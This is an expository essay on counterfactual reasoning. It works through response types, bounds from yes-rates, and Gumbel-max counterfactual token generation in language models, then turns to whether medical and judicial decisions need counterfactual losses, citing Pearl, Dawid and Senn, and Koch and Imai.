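The infinite tower is the least convincing part of the argument. A picker who knows that the swap was secret can stop at the first extra variable, or write down a model in which the choice is independent of the swap. Conditioning on "left" in that model leaves the probability at 1/2, with no special rule. By Huttegger's criterion, even the shift from the original model to the corrected one could have come from conditioning in some larger space, since none of the eight possible outcomes of the experiment starts with probability zero. But Ortega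 does establish that the picker must know which quantities are choices and what information each choice could depend on. Treating a choice as an intervention is also harder to defend when someone has predicted it, as in Newcomb's problem, because the choice may then be good evidence about what the predictor did.

To work out what would have happened with the other urn, the picker needs to know that the swap came before the choice of urn and that the colour came after it. The probabilities of the eight outcomes do not reveal this order. As Ortega observes, one could produce exactly the same probabilities by choosing the colour of the ball first, then whether to swap the urns, and then the urn.

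## How to compute a counterfactual posterior

A structural model specifies the causal order, which the probabilities in the urn experiment did not. It defines each quantity as a function of its causes and unobserved background factors. With such a model, we can compute a counterfactual posterior in three steps, which are the same for a patient, a coin or an AI system.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI oracle whether old bridges will last another winter, and the oracle answers yes or no. She tosses a coin to choose between two wordings of the question, wording 1 and wording 0. For each bridge, the oracle has a response type, which is the pair of answers it would give under the two wordings.

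| Response type | Answer to wording 1 | Answer to wording 0 | Share of bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | no | no | 0.4 |
| Yes only under wording 1 | yes | no | 0.3 |
| Yes only under wording 0 | no | yes | 0.1 |
| Always yes | yes | yes | 0.2 |

For one bridge she used wording 1, and the oracle said yes. She would trust that answer less if it depended on the wording, so she wants the probability that the oracle would also have said yes if she had used wording 0.

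### Infer, change, predict

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use the same steps to estimate how a hospital patient would have fared under different treatment. The steps for the bridge are as follows.

1. Infer the background factors. The oracle said yes to wording 1, which rules out "always no" and "yes only under wording 0". The two remaining types had shares of 0.3 and 0.2, so their probabilities are now 0.6 and 0.4.
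2. Change the input. Set the wording to 0 and leave the probabilities of the types as they are.
3. Predict. Under wording 0, only the "always yes" type gives a yes, so the probability is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

Without the first step, the engineer would get 0.3, the share of all bridges for which the oracle says yes to wording 0. That is the right forecast for a new bridge, but it ignores what she has learned about this one. If the oracle had said no to wording 1, the same steps would have given 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

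The coin toss matters in the first step because it ensures that the choice of wording gives no evidence about the type. If the engineer had instead chosen the wording herself, and used wording 1 twice as often for "always yes" bridges as for the rest, her use of wording 1 would be evidence for that type. The weights of the two remaining types would then be 0.3 × 1 and 0.2 × 2, and the answer would rise to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

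Four types are enough to describe how an oracle responds to two wordings, even if its answers depend on thousands of details. Once every detail except the wording is fixed, the answer depends on the wording alone, and there are only four ways to assign a yes or a no to two wordings. Balke and Pearl use this argument in *Counterfactual Probabilities* to replace any number of unknown factors with a single variable that records the response type. The number of types doubles with each added wording, so three wordings give eight types and ten give 1,024.

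### Two copies of one world

The steps are easy to do by hand for one question and one answer. For larger models, Balke and Pearl describe a method that standard software can carry out. They draw the model as a network with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the bridge example, the wording and the response type each have an arrow to the answer. A second copy of the wording and the answer, marked with stars, represents the imagined world. Both copies share one response type because the imagined change doesn't affect it.

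The engineer enters "wording 1" and "yes" in the first copy and forces the starred wording to be 0. Forcing the starred wording disconnects it from its usual causes, so its value is not evidence about them. The software then computes the probability of a starred yes by ordinary conditioning. The actual answer is evidence about the response type, which determines the starred answer. A single copy would not work because its wording would have to be both 1 and 0.

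In symbols, if o is what was observed, â* is the forced change and c* is the result in question, then

P(c* | â*, o) = Σ P(r) / P(o),

where r stands for a complete assignment of response types and the sum runs over the assignments that produce o in the actual world and c* in the imagined one. The coin toss selects wording 1 half the time, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the answer is 0.4 again.

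The method is more useful when someone acts on the oracle's answer. Suppose a supervisor uses the answer to decide whether to send an inspector. For 10 per cent of bridges she sends one whatever the oracle says, for 70 per cent she sends one only after a no, and for 20 per cent she never sends one. These habits are independent of the oracle's response types. In this case the oracle said yes and she sent nobody, which rules out the first group and leaves a probability of 7/9 that she would have sent an inspector after a no. The oracle would have said no to wording 0 with probability 0.6, so the probability that she would have sent an inspector under that wording is 0.6 × 7/9, or about 0.47.

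Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, reach a similar construction without taking causation as given. They start from Leonard Savage's account of decisions, in which an act and a state of the world together determine the outcome. A state of the world therefore determines what each act would lead to, just as a response type does.

In their main example, a doctor recommends a treatment or advises against it, the patient takes it or does not, and the patient recovers or does not. Suppose the doctor recommended it, and the patient took it and recovered. Would the patient have recovered if the doctor had advised against it? Three kinds of patient fit the facts:

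- one who follows advice and recovers only with the treatment;
- one who follows advice and would recover either way;
- one who takes the treatment whatever the doctor says, and recovers.

Only the first kind would have stayed ill. If the three kinds had prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability of recovery would be (0.1 + 0.1)/0.4, or one half.

Heckerman and Shachter's diagram duplicates only the decisions and the quantities that could differ under another decision, which can save work. When they add the patient's genotype to the example, their diagram needs 13 probabilities. Pearl's format needs 31 with the genotype included, and Balke and Pearl's needs 15 even without it.

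They also point out a difficulty with "changing the input". Suppose someone tests whether wealth makes a person happy by giving the person money and saying that it is stolen. This changes the person's wealth, but knowing that the money is stolen may also affect happiness directly. One must therefore already know something about causes to recognise a clean intervention. The same problem arises for the oracle if wording 0 is also longer or more formal than wording 1. The engineer's calculation is still correct for choosing between those two complete questions, but it does not isolate the effect of any one phrase. Heckerman and Shachter openly accept this kind of limit, since they define causes relative to the decisions under consideration.

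### What the yes-rates leave open

So far, the engineer has known the share of each response type. In practice she would have to estimate the shares from records, and she asks about each bridge only once. Suppose her records show that the oracle says yes to half the bridges under wording 1 and to 30 per cent under wording 0. They give her two equations:

- "always yes" + "yes only under wording 1" = 0.5;
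- "always yes" + "yes only under wording 0" = 0.3.

The four shares also add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns and two equations. Let t be the share of "always yes" bridges. The share that draws a yes only under wording 1 is then 0.5 − t, the share that draws a yes only under wording 0 is 0.3 − t, and the share that always draws a no is 0.2 + t. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.3. The counterfactual posterior is t/0.5, which can be anything from 0 to 0.6.

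The table shows four sets of shares that fit the records equally well.

| Response type | Lowest overlap | Independent answers | Original example | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Yes only under wording 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Yes only under wording 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always yes | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability of yes under wording 0, after a yes under wording 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

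The range is wide because both yes-rates are far from 0 and 1. It is much narrower in an example from Balke and Pearl, in which Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties Ann attends and 10 per cent of those she misses. Neither came tonight. If Bob misses parties with Ann only because he is sometimes ill or busy, Balke and Pearl put the chance that he would have come if Ann had at 90 per cent. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the chance is 100 per cent, because they did the same thing tonight and so he can't be angry. Bob's attendance follows Ann's so closely that, by the same algebra as for the bridges, the chance must be between 8/9 and 1 whatever the mechanism.

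In larger models, Balke and Pearl treat the known rates as constraints on the shares and use a computer to search for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities consistent with them. When this probability is not linear in the shares, the search may stop too early and return bounds that are too narrow.

Further beliefs can narrow the range. If the engineer is sure that wording 0 never gets a yes when wording 1 would get a no, the share of "yes only under wording 0" is zero, t is 0.3, and the answer is exactly 0.6. This is an example of monotonicity, which Oberst and Sontag describe as a plausible but untestable assumption. It is false in the original example, where a tenth of the bridges violate it and the correct answer is 0.4, but the engineer's records would look the same if it were true.

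The engineer cannot find t by collecting more records of this kind, because every value of t that fits the two yes-rates makes the records equally probable. For the same reason, a million guessing games could not show how many were rigged. She can use the records to learn the two rates, and with them the ends of the range, but her position within the range comes from her prior.

Suppose one engineer has a uniform prior over the possible values of t. Her mean for t is 0.15, so her counterfactual posterior is 0.3. A colleague who is convinced that wording 0 is the stricter test gets 0.6. Even if they pool their records for years and agree on every forecast about new bridges, they will still disagree about what the oracle would have output for this one.

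### Which quantities data can fix

Some counterfactual questions don't depend on t. The average effect of using wording 1 rather than wording 0 is 0.5 − 0.3, or 20 more yeses per hundred bridges, however the two answers are linked. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Inference* makes a similar distinction between population-level and sample-level quantities. Population-level quantities, such as a drug's average effect on everyone or on everyone of a certain age, depend only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. Sample-level quantities, such as the drug's effect on one patient or its average effect on the patients studied, also involve those patients' missing outcomes. Inferring a missing outcome from the observed one requires an assumption about how the two are linked.

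The paper's statistical example represents this link with a correlation, ρ, between each person's outcomes under the two treatments. The patient in the earlier example lived for six months on the lower dose. Suppose that patients like her live for an average of four months on that dose and ten on the higher one, with the same spread around both averages and a bell-shaped joint distribution. She lived two months longer than average, so her expected survival on the higher dose is 10 + 2ρ months. If ρ is 0, this is ten months, and the doctor learns nothing about the higher dose from her result on the lower one. Her expected survival is 11.8 months if ρ is 0.9 and 8.2 months if ρ is −0.9.

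We never observe both outcomes for the same patient, so we cannot estimate ρ from the data. A common assumption is that ρ is zero, which makes the two outcomes independent given the patient's recorded characteristics. Randomising treatment does not justify this assumption. A trial can ensure that the treatment a patient receives is unrelated to how that patient would respond, but according to the paper, no trial could, even in principle, ensure that an assumption about the link between the two outcomes holds.

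In a simulation with 50 subjects, the intervals for the effect on each subject were wider than those for the average effect on people with the same characteristics, although the point estimates were similar. A doctor who treated a group average as one patient's effect would therefore be overconfident about that patient. The overall average effect, however, was more uncertain for the whole population than for the 50 subjects, because the population estimate also included uncertainty about what the rest of the population was like.

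The outcome distributions that Steiner and Steel estimate are population-level quantities too. Their method uses martingale posteriors, which express uncertainty through predictions of unseen data instead of starting from a prior on a fixed set of parameters. They prove that the procedure converges for the causal models they consider, and apply it to the effects of zinc lozenges on colds, of vitamin A on child survival, and of job training. For the oracle, such a distribution is a yes-rate, so the range from 0 to 0.6 would remain.

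Data could fix t if a single query provided information about both wordings at once. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* proves that quantum mechanics makes this possible in a certain setting. The input and output are quantum bits, and each use of the oracle applies one of the four response types, drawn afresh according to their shares. Asking the two ordinary questions gives the same two equations as before. The experimenter can also prepare the input in an equal superposition of "wording 1" and "wording 0", and then measure the input and output together. One result of this measurement has probability

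(yes only under wording 1) + ¼ (always no) + ¼ (always yes).

With the engineer's yes-rates, this is 0.55 − t/2. It is 0.55 if t is 0, 0.45 if t is 0.2 and 0.40 if t is 0.3, so enough repetitions would reveal t. The first term counts in full because under that type the output always matches the input, and the measurement checks for that relation across both inputs together.

With more than two possible inputs, independent quantum queries still determine how the answers to any two are linked. They may not determine the joint pattern across three or more, but they can bound it more tightly than ordinary queries can. The advantage may not be unique to quantum mechanics, since a toy theory with a classical explanation reproduces it in the yes-or-no case. For most uses, the larger obstacle is that the inputs can't be put in superposition. Nobody can give a patient a superposition of two doses,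 and an AI model on an ordinary computer accepts one wording at a time. But a computer program offers another way to get two answers for one case.

### A model that samples its answers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and a routine called the sampler picks one at random. Suppose that for one bridge, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under wording 1 and 0.3 under wording 0, and gives "no" the remaining probability. The same numbers earlier represented shares of many bridges, but here they are probabilities for a single bridge, and the only hidden background factor is the sampler's randomness.

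The model's output under wording 1 was yes. As with the coin, the probability that it would have been yes under wording 0 depends on whether the imagined run uses fresh randomness or the same randomness. The probability is 0.3 with fresh randomness, but with the same randomness it depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

One method is the Gumbel-max scheme. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long upper tail, which ensures that the sampler picks each token with exactly its probability. With two tokens, the random numbers affect the choice only through their difference D, the number for "yes" minus the number for "no". The sampler picks "yes" when D exceeds log(P(no)/P(yes)). That threshold is 0 under wording 1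 and log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, under wording 0.

D exceeds 0 with probability 0.5 and exceeds 0.85 with probability 0.3. Any D above 0.85 is also above 0, so a yes under wording 0 guarantees a yes under wording 1. The probability the engineer wants is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the top of the range. Oberst and Sontag prove that the scheme satisfies monotonicity whenever there are two possible answers.

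With more than two answers, they propose a broader condition called counterfactual stability. It forbids a switch from the actual answer to another unless the change multiplies the other answer's probability by a larger factor. Their example has four outcomes, here labelled A to D, whose probabilities a change would alter as follows:

| Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
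| Probability after the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose B occurred. An older kind of sampler lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the outcome whose segment contains it. If the order is A, B, C, D, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, which is in C's segment after the change. If the order is A, B, D, C, it is in D's segment instead. Both samplers have the right probabilities before and after the change, so they can't be distinguished by their outputs under either set of probabilities, yet each assigns probability 1 to a different counterfactual outcome. The first result is also strange, because the change made C less likely and left B's probability the same. Under the Gumbel-max scheme, the outcome can't become C. It remains B with probability 0.77 and otherwise becomes D.

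Whether stability is the right condition depends on what is being modelled. For patients, it is an assumption about biology that nobody can check directly. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defends the Gumbel scheme mainly by its precedent in a long-standing psychological model of choice, and acknowledges that other samplers are possible. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites an objection by Haugh and Singal, who argue that stability needs a separate justification for each application and can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The dispute is easier to settle for a language model, because the sampler is software. The Gumbel answer is a fact about the system if that software uses Gumbel noise, and otherwise describes a different system with the same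 probabilities.

The scheme also favours the answer that actually occurred. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that observing a token always raises its probability in the imagined run, just as the yes under wording 1 raised the probability of a yes under wording 0 from 0.3 to 0.6. When an engineer tests how well an answer survives rewording, some of its apparent robustness therefore comes from the sampler's noise, not from the probabilities the model assigns to answers about the bridge.

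If no one recorded the noise, it can be inferred from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for each token in turn:

1. Draw a winning total for the token that actually appeared, from the distribution of the highest total.
2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, keeping each one below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's original score to recover a set of noise values that could have produced the text.

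They then feed these values to an altered version of the model to find what it would have written. Repeating the whole procedure gives samples from the counterfactual posterior. The procedure requires the original model's scores for every token as well as the text.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether changes to a model have side effects. They altered two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. One edit was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another to make it place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Other changes steered a model towards truthfulness, shifted how it represented gender, or trained it to follow instructions. For each pair of original and altered models, the original completed 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, most of them unrelated to the change. A change without side effects should have left nearly all of these completions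 the same.

The Louvre and koala edits came closest, but even their completions differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. After instruction training, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. Side effects also appeared in sentences about the Louvre itself. In one, the edit moved the museum's founding to Rome as intended, but also changed the date from 1308 to 1108 and made the founder a pope.

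These comparisons are more informative than comparisons of unrelated samples, because the noise is shared and cannot account for the difference. But the size of the difference is harder to interpret. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one small change early in a sentence can change everything after it. A distance of 15 per cent could come from many small side effects or from one early side effect that changed the tokens after it.

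*Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactual versions of student writing, instead uses recovered noise to adjust how closely new text resembles a reference text. This may be useful, but it is a weaker kind of counterfactual. Students don't choose their words with a Gumbel sampler, so the recovered noise belongs to the model used in the student's place, and the generated text may not be what the student would have written.

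### Rerunning the oracle

If the noise was saved, we don't need to infer it. Suppose the logged value of D is 1.2 and the model output yes for wording 1. Since 1.2 is above 0.85, the model would also have output yes for wording 0, and the counterfactual posterior is 1. If D was 0.4, the model would have output no for wording 0, and the posterior is 0. The earlier answer of 0.6 was the average of these posteriors over all the values of D that could have produced the yes. An engineer with a copy of the model can skip this arithmetic by running the copy on wording 0 with the saved noise and reading the output.

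She can also run both wordings on many bridges, using the same noise for both runs on each bridge. She then has two answers for each bridge and can count the response types, including the "always yes" share, which she could never learn from her ordinary records. The count is valid for the system as it runs if she uses its actual sampler.

Chatzi and colleagues implemented this kind of rerun for two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Saving a random number for every possible token at every position would take a lot of memory, so they saved only the state of the random number generator at each position and regenerated the noise from it. In one demonstration, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the story diverged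 after a few words. With the saved noise, it followed the original for longer, but then Captain Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Because the noise was the same, luck can't explain the happier ending, so the change of name must have altered the model's probabilities.

In a larger test, they took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token at random in each, and regenerated the rest. They did this twice per answer, for 4,000 comparisons. Continuations with the saved noise were closer to the originals than continuations with fresh noise, for both models and at every sampler setting they tried. They also tested the older sampler, which lays tokens along a line, on the Llama model. Saved noise still kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as under the Gumbel-max scheme, so the choice of sampler affects real text as well as contrived examples.

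Another experiment used reruns to look for bias. The models generated census records for fictional people, and the researchers changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Although men and women had the same median income in the Llama model's records, changing a man to a woman usually lowered the income or left it the same, and changing a woman to a man usually raised it or left it the same. When the researchers changed an Asian American person's race, the Ministral model tended to give that person less education. The evidence is modest because it comes from only 114 fictional people for one model and 158 for the other. It also shows only what the models would have written, not how sex affects real people's incomes.

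Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the generator's sequence, repeats the noise more simply, but only if each random draw goes to the same position as before. Chatzi and colleagues point out that this fails when part of the original answer becomes part of the new input. If the original answer had twenty tokens and the rerun begins after the tenth, the generator applies its first draw to the eleventh token. For the engineer, whose oracle replies with a single word, the seed is enough if the generator restarts at the beginning of each answer. It may fail if the oracle writes out its reasoning first. Wording 0 might make the reasoning one token longer, and the draw that decided between yes and no would then fall on a different word. Saving the noise by position does not solve this, because no arithmetic rule determines which word in the new reasoning corresponds to which in the old.

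An oracle that always picks the most probable token avoids the problem because it has no sampling noise. The copy must still start from the same state as the original. Chatzi and colleagues describe language models as stateless, meaning that they keep no memory between runs beyond the text they receive, which lets a rerun start from the same state. But many systems built around these models keep notes or past conversations. If the engineer asks wording 0 in the same conversation as wording 1, the earlier yes is part of the model's input and may make the model more likely to answer yes again. She would then learn how the oracle answers wording 0 after wording 1, instead of how it would have answered if she had asked wording 0 first. To avoid this, she needs to start the copy from a snapshot taken before she asked anything.

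Other parts of the context can change without anyone noticing. A company may update the model or its standing instructions, or the system may retrieve different documents. The rerun then differs from the original in the system as well as the wording. An engineer who has the old model and the old noise but not the old documents must infer what the documents contained, and she should average her results over the possibilities.

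A perfect copy of the software is not enough if the oracle consults the outside world. Suppose it reads live measurements from sensors on the bridge, and that after the first yes the city let heavy lorries cross. The sensors now measure a bridge that has carried those lorries. If the engineer asks the copy today, its answer will be about the bridge as it is now, so she needs the measurements from the time of the original question. To find out what would have happened to the bridge after a no, she also has to model the city's response and the effect of the traffic, because she cannot copy the bridge.

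## Which decisions need a counterfactual posterior

Most decisions don't need a counterfactual posterior. An engineer can sometimes rerun an AI oracle to see what it would have output under different conditions. Doctors can't return a patient to an earlier state and try a different treatment, so a patient's counterfactual posterior depends partly on assumptions that no data can check.

Suppose half of the patients who take a drug recover, and 30 per cent recover without it. If a doctor counts a recovery as 1 and anything else as 0, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.5 and withholding it 0.3, so she should give it. Each figure depends only on the outcomes of one act, so she doesn't need to know whether the patients who would recover without the drug would also recover with it. She can get both recovery rates from a trial.

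Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend this as the complete rule for choosing a treatment. If doses are scarce, they would first treat the patients whose chance of recovery treatment raises most. Any other rule that uses the same information produces fewer recoveries on average. They also consider a doctor who lacks some fact about her patient, such as a test result. Guessing the result gains her nothing, because averaging over the possible results gives the overall recovery rates she already had. They treat the patient's unseen outcomes under each treatment as missing facts that are likewise not worth guessing.

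### What an oracle's advice is worth

An agent can decide whether to consult an oracle without counterfactuals, by weighting each possible answer by its probability, even though only one answer will come. Consider a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 5 otherwise. Its expected value is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so without advice a gambler should abstain and get 0. With a perfect oracle, the gambler bets only after a yes, which comes with probability 0.3. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the advice is worth 3.

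If the oracle is right only 90% of the time, the probability that it says yes and the bet wins is 0.27, and the probability that it says yes and the bet loses is 0.07. Betting after every yes then has an expected value of 2.7 − 0.35 = 2.35. These figures are forecasts made before the oracle answers, so none of the imagined answers is contrary to fact, and the ordinary prior and reporting rule are enough.

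In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers expected utility. Skyrms presents the theorem in *The Value of Knowledge* and finds an earlier version in unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. The table shows how the theorem works for the perfect oracle by splitting each act's expected value according to the oracle's answer.

| | Oracle says yes | Oracle says no | Total |
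|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act for each answer | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Without the oracle, the gambler has to choose one act for both columns, but the oracle lets the gambler choose the better act in each. The total with the oracle can never be lower than the total without it, and it is higher if there is any chance that the answer will change the decision.

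Skyrms's conditions require that the information be free and that getting it not change the thing it is about. Costello violates the second requirement in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision-maker must also be certain of conditioning on the answer and then choosing the best act. Ulysses could not be certain of this because he expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he was right to avoid hearing it.

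Skyrms shows that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, but fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. The counterexample is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and a clear box holds $1,000. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Before the player chooses, the predictor offers a free look inside the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was there, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the evidential reasoner turns down the free look.

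### A penalty for doing harm

A decision needs a counterfactual posterior when the value of an outcome depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the doctor subtracts 1 from the score whenever a patient fails to recover on the drug but would have recovered without it. Let h be the share of such patients. The score for giving the drug becomes 0.5 − h, and the score for withholding it stays at 0.3.

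| | Less harm | More harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovers only without the drug (h) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Recovers either way | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score for giving the drug** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Score for withholding it** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The doctor should give the drug in the first column and withhold it in the second. Her choice changes at h = 0.2. Both columns fit the recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so she could not learn from a trial which column she was in. These rates leave the same freedom as the oracle's yes-rates for the bridges.

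The drug fails in half of the patients who take it. If c is the probability that a patient whose treatment failed would have recovered without the drug, then h = 0.5 × c, and the doctor should give the drug as long as c is below 0.4. This c is a counterfactual posterior, but she needs it before she has treated anyone, so she has to anticipate what she would believe about a patient after seeing the drug fail.

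The value of h can affect her decision only if the penalty is above two-thirds. Since h cannot exceed 0.3, a penalty of 0.5, for example, would lower the drug's score to 0.35 at worst, which still beats 0.3.

She also doesn't need to know h if she penalises omissions as heavily as acts. Suppose she also subtracts 1 whenever she withholds the drug from someone who needed it to recover. In both columns this group is larger than h by 0.2, so withholding scores 0.3 − (h + 0.2) = 0.1 − h. Giving the drug scores 0.5 − h, which is better by 0.4 whatever h is. The doctor therefore needs to know h only because she thinks harming a patient is worse than failing to save one. Many people think so too, and the medical maxim "do no harm" suggests it.

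### When the recovery rates are enough

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which penalties of this kind one can evaluate with data. Their loss, a negative utility, may depend on the decision and on the outcomes of all the available options. They assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, past treatment was unrelated to how each person would respond, and that every option had some chance of being chosen.

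Under these assumptions, they prove that data can determine how any two policies compare in expected loss if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and the outcome of a single option. It may also include a term that depends on all the outcomes together but not on the decision, because such a term adds the same amount to every policy's loss. The doctor's penalty for harm is not additive, since it applies only to a particular combination of two outcomes. With equal penalties for acts and omissions, the loss becomes additive, which is why h cancelled out.

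The statistician Leonard Savage defined regret as the gap between the outcome one gets and the best outcome any option would have given. It is additive too, because the best available outcome does not depend on what one chooses. The doctor's expected regret is h if she gives the drug and h + 0.2 if she withholds it. She cannot calculate either number from the recovery rates, but she knows the first is lower.

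Koch and Imai show that when there are only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some standard loss, meaning one that depends only on the decision and what actually happens. So for a choice between two options, a counterfactual loss is either unnecessary or impossible to evaluate from such data alone.

With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to recommendations that no standard loss would reproduce. In slides from a 2025 talk, Koch and Imai describe a doctor who, to avoid overtreatment, penalises any treatment when a milder one would have worked. In a similar case, suppose she can leave a skin infection alone, prescribe a cream or prescribe harsh tablets. A recovery counts as 1, and she subtracts 0.5 for each milder option that would also have cured the patient. Forty per cent of patients recover if left alone and 85 per cent on the tablets.

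| Recovery rate with the cream | Score for leaving it alone | Score for the cream | Score for the tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 55% | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

When the cream improves, the doctor switches from the tablets to no treatment, even though the cream is not the best option in either row. This could not happen with a standard loss, which compares the tablets and no treatment only on their own results. The doctor can calculate all of this from three recovery rates, but it is an odd way to choose a treatment, and being able to estimate a loss does not justify using it.

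The distinction is easier to accept in Koch and Imai's courtroom example, where a judge can release someone before trial, release them under supervision or detain them. The loss is additive if the judge penalizes detaining a person who would have committed no crime under a milder decision. It is no longer additive if the judge also adds a special penalty for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime that supervision would have prevented.

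We can also remove the difficulty by assuming that the drug never turns a recovery into a failure, which makes h zero. Koch and Imai prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a monotonicity assumption of this kind makes every counterfactual loss additive. But as with the bridges, we cannot confirm this assumption from the recovery rates.

### Dawid's objection

Dawid and Senn think that doctors should not use counterfactuals to choose treatments, a practice they call "dangerously misguided". They are responding to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who want doctors to consider both the probability that a treatment harms a patient and the probability that it benefits the patient by causing a recovery that would not have happened otherwise.

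In an example that Dawid and Senn take from Mueller and Pearl, 49 per cent of patients in a trial recover with a drug and 21 per cent recover without it, and these rates are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 70 per cent of men take the drug. Of all men, 49 per cent take it and recover, and 21 per cent decline it and recover. The trial gave the drug to men regardless of what they would have chosen, and 49 per cent of them recovered. Men who would choose the drug already account for all of those recoveries, so men who would decline it must never recover on it. By the same reasoning, men who would choose it never recover without it. The drug therefore benefits 49 per cent of men and harms 21 per cent. Different figures for women's choices imply that it benefits 28 per cent of women and harms none.

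A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit would not treat men, because treatment harms 21 per cent of them and helps 49 per cent, and 3 × 21 is more than 49. Under this policy, 21 per cent of her male patients recover instead of 49 per cent, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) similarly argues that when a disease is fatal, a policy based on counterfactuals will in general lead to more deaths.

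Dawid and Senn add that finding out what the patient wants would be better. If the doctor treats the men who would choose the drug and leaves the others untreated, 49 + 21 = 70 per cent recover. The data determine the exact rates of benefit and harm only because a man's preference predicts so much about his response, and a doctor can ask him what he prefers.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could obtain such exact figures in practice, because the calculation assumes that people inside and outside the trial are alike. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical designs. Patients in the two sub-studies differed in important ways from the start, and even among those who took the same drug, results differed between the sub-studies.

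Most radically, they object that there may be no fact about how a patient would have fared on the other treatment. They argue that such facts make sense only if the laws of physics and the present state of the universe determine everything that will happen. Even then, nobody knows enough to use them. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's proposal "utterly meaningless".

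Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that statisticians should not tell people what to value. The standard rule produces the most recoveries, but a doctor may also care about avoiding harm. In their example, a judge can release people or demand cash bail. Suppose that 6/7 of people avoid rearrest under bail and 5/6 avoid it if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14 per cent of people and leads to one for about 12 per cent who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge who thinks that harm done by state coercion should count double would choose release, and this seems a defensible view.

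Koch and colleagues point to additive losses and a cautious method as ways to handle missing data. The cautious method is to judge each policy by its worst case among the joint distributions that fit the data. The worst case for the doctor's original drug is h = 0.3, so she would withhold it under this method.

The reply about values is convincing, because the doctor's asymmetry is a moral view, which arithmetic about recoveries cannot refute. The doubt about the facts is harder to answer, because the 12 per cent comes entirely from the assumption of independence. The two rates alone allow any figure from 0 to 14 per cent. The judge should demand bail if the true figure is below about 2.4 per cent, so even a judge with clear values and perfect records may not know whether to demand it.

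### Outcomes that depend on chance

The same numbers can describe the choice in *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) between two revolvers, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose that surviving counts only when the other revolver would have killed, and that it counts half as much with the safer revolver as with the riskier one. If the outcomes are independent, the safer revolver scores half of 1/7, or 3/42, and the riskier one scores 5/42, so the rule recommends the revolver that is more likely to kill.

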